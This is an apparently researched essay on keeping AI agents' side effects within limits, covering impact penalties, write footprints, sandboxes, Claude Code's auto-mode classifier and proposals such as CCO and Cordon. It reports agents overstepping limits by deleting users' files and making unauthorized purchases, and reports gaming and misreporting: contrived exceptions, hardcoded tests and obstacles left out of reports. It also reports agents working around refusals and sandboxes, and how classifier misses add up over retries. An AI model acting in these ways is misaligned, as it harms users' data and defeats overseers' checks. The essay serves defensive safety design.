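*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent creates the conditions that permit otherwise forbidden behavior. In one example, a driverless tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which earns more reward, and then speeds to make up the time. In another, an agent is allowed to buy electricity from the national grid only if it has drawn less than it needs from a shared pool. It draws slightly too little so that it can buy cheap grid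 power and store it.

Alcaraz allows an agent to use an exception that it caused while pursuing another legitimate goal, if it had no other way to reach that goal. Even when something else causes the exception, the agent should follow the rule if it can reach its goal that way. For example, a driverless car should take a detour around a blocked road even if the blockage allows it to drive on the pavement.

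The agent learns separate Q-values for breaking rules, for using exceptions it caused, and for task reward. It compares actions on these values strictly in that order, so task reward matters only when actions tie on the first two. Alcaraz counts an agent as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely.

Alcaraz compared four ways of choosing actions on six small examples:

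- maximizing reward gave the intended behavior in one;
- the strict ordering gave it in four;
- also considering goals and general compliance gave it in five;
- allowing for exceptions caused by another legitimate goal gave it in all six.

These examples show that an agent's rules can distinguish an honest use of an exception from a contrived one. They provide little evidence about larger settings, because Alcaraz designed the cases, decided which behavior was correct and gave every action a predictable result.

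A designer could add the same distinction to the guarantee by allowing the deletion only if the disk is full and the agent did not fill it. The checker would then need a record of who used the space. To apply Alcaraz's test of responsibility, it would also need to predict what would have happened under other actions, much as an impact penalty does.

### Harm outside the condition

A sound checker can't prevent effects that its description of the world omits, and optimization makes those effects more likely. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, 50 of them harmful, and the checker blocks 48 of the harmful ones. An agent that picks at random from the remaining 952 chooses a harmful plan about 0.2% of the time. If the two harmful plans the checker missed are also the fastest, an agent that searches thoroughly for the fastest plan will always choose one of them. The share of harmful plans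 that a checker blocks is therefore a poor measure of how well it will restrain a capable agent.

Another gap is that Jones's guarantee restricts only the agent's own steps. An agent could keep its promise never to rewrite the log and still ask another agent to do it. Other agents may well agree, as many did in *The Helpful Agent Problem*.

The parallel rule suggests fixing this by giving every actor a guarantee. If the other program may not rewrite old entries either, the request can't succeed. This is easier than extending a penalty to every helper, because a checker can enforce the same relation on each program without measuring the program's power. But two agents might still each trigger the exception the other needs. Alcaraz leaves this kind of cooperation to future work.

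### Voiding a promise by breaking its assumption

Jones's specifications bind the agent only while others keep to the rely condition. Whether an agent can exploit this loophole depends on how the designer interprets the guarantee condition. *On Rely-Guarantee Reasoning* (van Staden, 2015) divides the literature into two groups. Let σ and σ′ be the states before and after a step, and let *G* be the guarantee.

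- On the *conditional* reading, (σ, σ′) must satisfy *G* if the run started in a state the precondition allows and everyone else has kept to the rely condition.
- On the *unconditional* reading, (σ, σ′) must satisfy *G* whatever the starting state and whatever anyone else has done.

Suppose the log has 12 entries and the agent relies on nobody else adding any. The agent guarantees never to change an existing entry, and its program writes a new one on line 13. If the colleague breaks the rely condition by adding entry 13 first, the agent overwrites it. The agent has still kept its guarantee on the conditional reading, but on the unconditional reading the program never met its specification, because it contains a step that could overwrite an entry.

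An agent can therefore void its promise only if the conditional reading applies and it can influence whether others keep to the rely condition. If it can't, it has to wait for them to break the condition on their own. But if it can persuade the colleague to add an entry, it has a reason to do so whenever overwriting the log would be useful.

The unconditional reading removes this incentive and has modest drawbacks. Van Staden proves that most of the same rules for reasoning about programs remain valid under it, but the developer has to make each step safe in every state, as a single-step append would be here.

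A promise to achieve a goal is harder to make unconditional, because others may be able to prevent it. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, study software that constructs a strategy satisfying the condition "if the assumption holds, the system achieves its goal". Such software often finds strategies that satisfy this condition by making the assumption false.

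In one example, two robots share a maze of six cells. The first must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The designer assumes that the second will keep returning to the lower left and upper right corners, so that it never blocks the passage permanently. A synthesis tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot can move to the lower left corner and stay there forever. The second robot can then never visit that corner, so the assumption fails and the first robot has technically met its specification without doing its job.

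Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that, at every point in a run, the other robot must still have some way to fulfill the assumption. Their algorithm finds a strategy in which the robots take turns using the passage. Its worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of states, as the standard algorithm's does. The designer can't state the requirement as another condition on a single run, because it concerns what the other robot could still do. The method also needs an accurate model of the other actor, which is easier to write for a robot in a maze than for a colleague.

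### Which failures grow with capability

Both offsetting and blocking other people's changes result from the choice of baseline. They occur even in tiny gridworlds, and a baseline that removes the incentive for them works however capable the agent is. Similarly, no agent can void a promise, however capable it is, if a sound checker enforces the guarantee unconditionally. Careless violations, such as saving an out-of-date copy of the log, should become rarer as agents improve.

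The failures most likely to grow are those that depend on the agent finding something the designer missed, such as an error in a learned measure, an effect outside the condition, an exception the agent can trigger or another actor who will help. Impact that the agent causes despite the penalty can grow too, because a better planner finds more valuable shortcuts. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training, but one training run isn't enough to show how it changes with capability in general. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) lists hardcoding test cases and downplaying problems among the things current AIs routinely do to score well, and describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent.

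Researchers could measure the effect of search by having an agent repeat the same tasks while comparing 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plans before acting. They would test it with a learned penalty and with a fixed checker, then have people inspect the whole workspace, including things that neither limit covers. If unmeasured harm rose with the number of plans while measured impact stayed the same, the agent would be finding plans that get around the limit. If that harm didn't rise, the limit would remain effective for up to 1,000 plans.

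Højmark and colleagues' method could test whether training teaches a model to protect its grade instead of the files. One copy of the model would learn that graders penalize deleted files but users don't mind, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy deleted fewer files than the second, and the gap widened at later checkpoints, training would be teaching the model to protect its grade.

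## What deployed coding agents show

Coding agents in everyday use have both kinds of limit. OpenAI trains the models behind Codex, its coding agent, to leave users' edits alone. By default, it also runs Codex in a sandbox that blocks writes outside the project folder. Anthropic's Claude Code offers a third design, in which fixed rules allow routine actions and a language model judges the rest. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, much of it in *system cards*, OpenAI's reports on a new model's tests and safeguards.

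### Rewarding a model for not reverting edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a problem much like the out-of-date copy of the log. A user changes a file while the agent is working, and the agent restores its own version. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. It therefore changed the reinforcement learning:

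1. The model worked on its task as usual.
2. A simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work.
3. The model earned reward if it did not revert those edits during the run.

This reward works like an impact penalty. If the bonus for not reverting the edits is β, a run that leaves them alone earns *r* + β and a run that reverts them earns *r*, so reverting lowers the reward by β, as a subtracted penalty would. The baseline is the workspace as the user left it, so the model doesn't have the incentive to undo other people's changes that a starting-state baseline would create.

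However, the reward measures only one kind of non-interference, not impact in general. In the shared workspace, an agent could preserve every line the colleague had just typed, delete the backup *b*, and still receive the full bonus. OpenAI chose what the reward would protect, much as the author of a protect-list does.

A model could also earn this bonus by never reverting anything, which would make it useless for cleaning up after itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder exercise, in which the model had to undo its own changes after a long run while protecting the simulated user's work. GPT-5.5 did this significantly better than GPT-5.4, but it did worse on a closely related task. When OpenAI had both models continue real coding sessions from inside the company, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own, although nearly all the misbehavior in that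 comparison was minor. Checking a guarantee condition would also require knowing who wrote what, but a checker could read that from a record kept outside the model.

### The sandbox as a write footprint

On a user's own computer, the Codex sandbox uses operating system security features, such as Seatbelt on a Mac, to limit file edits to the current workspace and turn off network access. In the cloud, Codex works in an isolated container that also has no network access by default.

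The sandbox enforces a write footprint. The operating system blocks any forbidden write, whatever the model intended. Cutting off network access also stops the agent from emailing the colleague's notes to a stranger.

But the sandbox lets the agent overwrite or delete anything in the project folder, including any notes, logs or backups kept there. The conflicting-edit training is meant to help protect files inside the folder, which the sandbox does not do. The user can also approve running a command with full access if it fails inside the sandbox.

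### Overwrite scores

OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a task without overwriting user changes and data that the testers deliberately put in the way. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable. The last column divides the second score by the first.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and finished the task | Share of non-overwriting runs that finished |
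|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score in the first column, so the second is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5 in the second column, although it overwrote data in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had previously added cautious instructions to the prompt to reduce overwriting. For GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, because it wanted the models to work more independently. The test is deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often the models overwrite files in ordinary use.

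OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section on this test, but it reports destructive actions in simulated workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items make mistakes easy. OpenAI ran the models with and without a *confirmation policy*, written instructions about when to ask the user before acting.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
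|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Written instructions stopped Sol's destructive actions in this test, but not its other misbehavior, such as unauthorized purchases. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would beat Sol's 0.83 on overwriting.

OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tool responses. An automated monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times for serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In a similar comparison on 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66. Astra may have done better partly because it suspected a test more often, since its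 reasoning mentioned that it might be in one in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models, the newest, behave much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often leave known obstacles out of their reports. A user who relies on the agent's report to learn what happened to a file might therefore miss damage to it.

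GPT-6 Astra also handles stated limits better than unstated ones. It powers OpenAI's always-on personal agents, called dots. When a test explicitly changed a dot's permissions partway through a task, the dot respected the change in all 17 cases. In another test, dots had to work out the limits of each new task from business records and common sense. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. The two tests differ in other ways, but the pattern fits Qu and colleagues' finding that Claude Code stayed within scope when the prompt stated what the user had authorized.

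Training an agent to be more careful can make it less useful. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the need to balance staying within scope against "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, but OpenAI held it back partly because it did not stay within its authorization well enough. Designers face the same trade-off when they choose how heavily to weight an impact penalty.

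### The file deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and users soon reported that it had deleted their files. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, which draws on The Register's coverage, describes two cases. The investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost every file on a Mac. The same model also deleted the software engineer Bruno Lemos's entire production database, a few hours after Lemos had defended the model to colleagues and blamed Shumer for running it with full access.

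Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of the deletions. It found that they most commonly happened when users ran Codex in full-access mode without the sandbox or *auto-review*, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake.

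Sottiaux did not explain exactly how the mistake happened, but an agent could make it by setting $HOME to a scratch folder in one command and deleting whatever $HOME points to in another. If the new setting applied only to the first command, the second would delete the user's real home folder.

According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, OpenAI responded by updating the model's standing instructions, steering more users toward safer permission settings and adding safeguards. Sottiaux also promised a fuller account of the incident. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's view that such deletions are extremely rare but should not happen even in unprotected mode. It adds that system prompts urging the model to be especially persistent make destructive actions more likely. In September, OpenAI began monitoring GPT-6 Astra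 for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use it with tools. This monitoring is not limited to file deletion.

The incident supports the case for an enforced footprint, mainly because a working sandbox blocks the deletion whatever mistake the model makes, provided the home folder is outside the workspace. The condition is also easy to state, since it only involves comparing the files outside the workspace before and after each step. The explanation fits Shumer's case better than Lemos's, because deleting a home folder would not normally destroy a production database. A sandbox that blocks the network would keep an agent away from a remote database, but only until the user opens a connection to it.

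The reports are weak evidence about how much the sandbox reduces risk, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many sessions ran in each mode or how many of them lost files. Suppose 90% of deletions happened in full-access mode. The deletion rate per session would be 81 times as high in that mode as elsewhere if 10% of sessions used it, but the same if 90% did. People who choose full access may also give the agent larger and riskier jobs. OpenAI could isolate the sandbox's effect by running the same tasks with and without it on disposable computers.

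OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' work, and some users still lost their files, so the training was not enough on its own. The incident doesn't show that training against interference is useless, though, because the same model without it might have done worse, and OpenAI hasn't published that comparison. The overwrite test also measures a different kind of failure from running a cleanup command on the wrong target.

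### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of these requests, and many stop reading them carefully. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a sequence of automatic decisions:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, along with anything the user has specifically permitted. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as unrestricted access to the command line.
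2. Another fixed rule allows file edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control.
3. A *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each action, judges everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

The fixed rules at the start can allow actions but not block them. The rules for blocking are in the classifier's instructions, which list more than 20 kinds of forbidden action, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. The classifier also considers exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. Auto mode therefore combines written rules with a learned judgment about whether they apply.

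The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing to the classifier that a dangerous action is safe, and it keeps the classifier from seeing instructions hidden in a web page. Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could also see the explanations and tool results.

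The three designs leave different gaps in the shared workspace.

| Damage | Conflicting-edit training | Codex sandbox | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting notes in the project with the file-editing tool | Discourages it if the colleague has just edited them | Allows it | Allows it without review |
| Deleting the backup in the project with a shell command | Doesn't measure it | Allows it | Leaves it to the classifier |
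| Deleting a home folder outside the project | Doesn't measure it | Blocks it | Leaves it to the classifier |

The classifier's quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as safe. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls from its employees, on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on invented attempts to leak data.

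| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms by about 95% but let through more than twice as many overeager actions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any damage nobody noticed. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its error rates may change with a newer model.

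In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to a *force-push*, which can erase earlier versions of the code. A fixed rule against force-pushes would also block the ones users want. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

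When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try something else. Auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If the classifier missed each dangerous attempt independently with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

Similar attempts probably tend to fail together, so the real figure may be lower. Anthropic describes auto mode as much safer than running without checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review of important systems.

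### What agents do after a refusal

The home-folder deletions were accidents, so they don't show how well a sandbox contains an agent that tries to get around it. OpenAI tested a milder form of this by starting models just after auto-review had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning or "access denied" message, Sol looked for another way to do the forbidden thing in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote both tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them.

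Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that, in most of the cases it covered, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A more capable model may also be able to break the sandbox. On Sandbox Bench, a cybersecurity test whose targets include software for controlling outgoing network traffic, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. These results cast doubt on the assumption that an agent can act only through approved channels, though they don't show that Astra can escape the sandbox on a Codex user's computer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from its models' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face in July that OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now combines sandboxes with monitoring and requires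 stronger evidence of aligned behavior during training.

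## Proposals that combine the two

Claude Code's auto mode applies written rules and a learned judgment one after the other. Other designs join a limit and a penalty more closely. A designer can adjust the penalty weight until the agent meets a stated limit, calculate the penalty from written rules, or keep the limit separate while the agent maximizes reward. A designer can also hold back the agent's changes and inspect them before they affect anyone else. These designs differ most in whether a large enough reward can still lead the agent to make a forbidden change.

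### Adjusting the penalty weight after each loss

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati, replaces the fixed penalty weight λ with one that rises after harm and falls after safe steps. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), takes the form of its penalty from attainable utility preservation. In place of Q-values it uses scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models. The designer names a safe default action *a*₀, for example asking the user. If *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is evaluator *i*'s score for action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

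Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀) |

The agent has its own score *U*(*s*, *a*) for each action. At step *t* it takes the action with the highest value of

*U*(*s*, *a*) − λₜ Δ(*s*, *a*)

and chooses the default if there is a tie. It then observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes to

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment.

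Suppose the agent in the shared workspace keeps running out of storage. Each time, it can delete a backup, which it scores at 1.0, or ask first, which it scores at 0.4. The evaluators' scores for the two actions differ by 2 in total. Every deletion destroys something the colleague needed, a loss of 1. The designer sets α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, and λ starts at 0.2.

| Round | λ | Value of deleting | Choice | Loss | Next λ |
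|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | Delete | 1 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3 | Ask | 0 | 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 | Ask | 0 | 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 |

The weight keeps falling by 0.05 a round until it reaches 0.25 in round 10, and the agent deletes another backup. From then on it deletes one every ten rounds, which is the 10% the designer allowed.

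### A limit on the rate of harm

Let λ̄ be the weight at which the agent always prefers the default, which is 0.6/2 = 0.3 in this example. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first *T* steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / *T*

After 100 rounds this comes to 0.1 + 1.2/100 = 0.112. By then the agent has deleted 11 backups, an average of 0.11.

The proof is short. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss exceeds α by the total rise in λ divided by η*T*. But λ can never exceed λ̄ by more than η, because above λ̄ the agent always takes the default, causes no loss, and λ falls again. The excess therefore shrinks as *T* grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. Besides assuming finitely many states and actions and a starting weight no higher than λ̄ + η, the theorem requires that

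- the default never causes a loss;
- every other action has a penalty above zero;
- the agent observes the loss after each step.

The last condition is hard to meet for backups, because the colleague may not notice for months that one is missing. A delay of up to *D* steps adds only *D*/*T* to the bound, and random errors in the observed losses average out, but consistent errors don't. For example, if nobody ever reports a missing backup, CCO treats deletion as harmless and keeps lowering λ.

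Even when all the conditions hold, CCO limits how often harm happens but does not forbid any single harm. With a 1% target, an agent could delete the only copy of a live system's credentials in one step out of 100 and still meet the bound. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend using it alongside checks on individual actions.

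### Tests on code and text games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real programming problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches, each seeing only four random files from the project. The least thorough patch served as the safe default.

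The table's last column is a comparison calculated from the results. It gives the expected share of problems solved by choosing at random between the most and least thorough patches, with the odds set to produce the same rate of planted flaws.

| Method | Patches with planted flaws | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
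| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CCO, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

CCO came close to its targets, but it solved only slightly more problems than a weighted coin toss would have. One reason may be that Δ counts every difference from the default, so a patch that the evaluators rate much higher than the default also receives a large penalty.

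A coin toss would require knowing the rate of sabotage in advance, though, while CCO adapts to changes in the rate. In another test, the rate jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. At the higher rate, CCO with a 5% target let through flaws in 6.1% of cases, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

The second benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of text adventure games in which a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Without CCO, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% in one game and earned a reward of 54.0. A 15% target cut violations to 12.7% with no loss of reward. A 5% target cut them to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 from always taking the least harmful action. A language model labeled the violations in every available action, so CCO had quick feedback, which a shared workspace usually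 lacks.

### Penalties computed from written rules

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi's method for training agents to follow written rules, a program checks every action. A violation subtracts a penalty λ, and completing a required step adds a credit β. The training algorithm applies each to the action responsible, so the model learns which action to change.

The algorithm runs the model several times on the same task and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. If every run fails, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. Penalizing rule violations can give failed runs different scores, which lets the model learn from them, but it can also train the model to do nothing. Suppose four failed runs break three, two, one and zero rules, and the last breaks none because it did nothing. With a penalty of 1 per violation, the scores are −3, −2, −1 and 0. The idle run is farthest above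 the average, so training reinforces it most. If the third run had also completed the task and earned 5, the scores would be −3, −2, 4 and 0, and training would mostly reinforce the third run.

Li and Shi confirmed this danger by training a model to prove theorems with only a penalty for failed steps. Success fell to essentially zero on all three *seeds*, meaning repeated training runs with different random choices. Adding a credit for good steps rescued one seed, but the other two still collapsed. The researchers recommend four rules for designing a penalty:

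- Penalize specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress, because an idle agent takes no unproductive steps.
- Keep the task reward as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for doing the right thing.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes does the right thing during training, and that it can't game the check.

The last rule matters because training can reinforce only what the agent tries. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. The agent never did this by chance, so every method that relied on reward alone failed until the researchers supplied a demonstration.

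On TerminalBench, a hard benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. The agent took about 13 productive actions per run, compared with about 4 without the penalty, so it was not avoiding harm by doing less. The rules have to suit the task. On an airline customer-service benchmark, general rules such as "confirm before calling" soon led the agent to stop acting, because it could obey them by never making the risky calls.

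RLVP uses the rules only to train the model, so nothing stops a violation after deployment unless a checker also enforces them.

### Keeping the limit separate from the reward

*Constrained reinforcement learning* treats reward and harm as two separate totals. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the problem as

maximize *J*(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*

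where π is the policy, *J* is its expected reward, *J*_C is its expected cost and *d* is the limit on cost. Algorithms often solve this by searching for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of *J*(π) − λ(*J*_C(π) − *d*)

Lagrangian algorithms alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ, the multiplier on the cost, which tends to rise while the cost is above the limit and fall while it is below. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses one of these algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian, which learns separate value functions for reward and cost.

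An adjustable weight can work when no fixed weight does, as in the earlier example of an agent that should move 25% of the time. The average safety score is −0.6 in a round where the agent always moves and 0.2 in a round where it never does. If the weight λ rises by 0.6η after the first kind of round and falls by 0.2η after the second, it stays near 1, and the agent moves in one round out of four.

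As with CCO, the limit applies to an average. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, keeps hard limits out of the reward and enforces them in the surrounding system. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) keeps a fixed λ and shows that a hard cap on cost guarantees a bound on the agent's true performance. That result depends on a formula specific to the paper's one environment.

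### Ranking the task and its side effects

Another way to keep the two apart is to rank them. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, had an agent learn a penalty for side effects from human feedback or its own exploration. They ranked the task first and side effects second, but let the agent give up a stated amount of task performance, called *slack*, to cause less damage. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates slack with a traveler willing to take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible time.

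Suppose the agent in the workspace can finish in 10 minutes by deleting the backup *b*, in 11.5 by compressing its own old drafts, or in 30 by waiting for the colleague's permission. With 20% slack, it may take up to 12 minutes, so it compresses the drafts and leaves *b* alone. If there is nothing to compress, it deletes *b*, however much the colleague needs it. Slack is easier to choose than λ because it is in the same units as task performance. But it limits only how much task performance the agent will give up to avoid harm, not the harm itself.

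Saisubramanian and colleagues found that their method reduced side effects, but different kinds of feedback biased which side effects the agent learned to recognize. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to damage caused by interactions between agents.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reverses the ranking. A learned measure scores each action from 0 to 1 based on the lowest limit on harm the agent could guarantee if it took that action and then chose well. A lower limit gives a higher score. The agent may take only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none do. It chooses among the permitted actions according to its own reward.

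In one situation, a thirsty person needs water within two steps, but the only water is poisoned. If the agent spends the first step on its own task, nobody is harmed yet, but the agent no longer has time to replace the water and deliver it. That action scores 0.2, and only replacing the water passes. The limit is therefore partly learned and accounts for delayed harm, yet no reward can outweigh it. Balogh shows that a fixed penalty could have the same effect only if the agent's possible gains are bounded and the penalty is large enough.

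The agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, but the test worlds were tiny and fully specified, and the guarantee requires a correct model of each action's consequences. A strict ranking of goals is also too rigid for many purposes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) recommends one only for goals that people won't trade off, and suggests staying inside a sandbox as a possible first priority.

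### Holding changes back or undoing them

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that delays an agent's effects until it can examine the task as a whole:

1. The agent's file changes go into a private copy, which the agent can read but nobody else sees.
2. Emails and other external actions wait in an outbox.
3. Cordon records which earlier results each change or message came from.
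4. It checks all of this together, then either releases the changes or discards them.

This makes guarantee conditions more useful because the checker can treat a whole task as one step. To enforce a limit of three deletions, the checker no longer needs a counter. It only has to test whether |*F* − *F′*| ≤ 3, where *F* is the set of files before the task and *F′* is the set afterward. The agent can also create and remove scratch files without violating a strict write footprint. In one test, a cleanup command would have deleted many files inside a folder where the agent had permission to work. A sandbox would have allowed this, but Cordon counted the pending deletions and discarded them.

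Cordon stopped the harmful effects in all 45 risky workflows that Chen and colleagues tested. Methods modeled on existing defenses stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. The researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's checks are designed to catch, so the result is little evidence of how it handles risks its checks don't cover. Cordon had no measurable effect on success at ordinary tasks. The average time for the risky workflows rose by 23% when the user approved every request.

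*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent change outside services and undoes the changes if necessary. It takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs. For a remote database, it saves the affected rows before each change and records how to reverse it. To go back, it applies these reversals, starting with the most recent change. It rejects any request it doesn't know how to undo. Planarian added only 1–3% to completion times, but its prototype can't reverse changes to outside services other than databases.

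Undoing changes is harder when other people are working on the same data. Suppose the agent changes a record from "draft" to "final", and a colleague then changes it to "approved". If Planarian reverses the agent's change, the record goes back to "draft" and the colleague's approval is lost. Guo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody else alters the data the agent can see or change, which is in effect a rely condition. That assumption fails in a shared workspace, so a designer has to treat each reversal as a new step that must satisfy the agent's guarantee.

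Delaying changes makes the copy of the log *l* more likely to be out of date, because the colleague has longer to add entries to the real log. When the system releases the changes, it should therefore append the agent's new entries to the current log.

### A layered design for the workspace

We can now combine a write footprint, enforced from outside the agent, with a penalty that guides its choices inside the footprint. The agent works on a private copy. When it finishes, a checker compares the proposed result with the current workspace and releases it only if

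- the draft *d*, the end of the log *l* and files the agent created are the only things that change;
- every existing log entry stays as it is;
- nobody else has changed *d* since the agent copied it;
- the user has approved any outgoing messages.

The penalty applies to the changes the footprint allows. It increases with the amount of text the agent changes, the number of log entries it adds and the space its new files take up.

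Suppose the agent is considering four plans. With λ = 0.5, their scores are as follows.

| Plan | Task reward | Measured impact | Reward minus penalty | Within the footprint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete *b* to make room, then edit | 10 | 4 | 8 | No |
| Rewrite the whole draft | 9 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Edit only the requested paragraph | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

With only the penalty, the agent deletes *b*. With only the footprint, it rewrites the whole draft. With both, it edits the paragraph.

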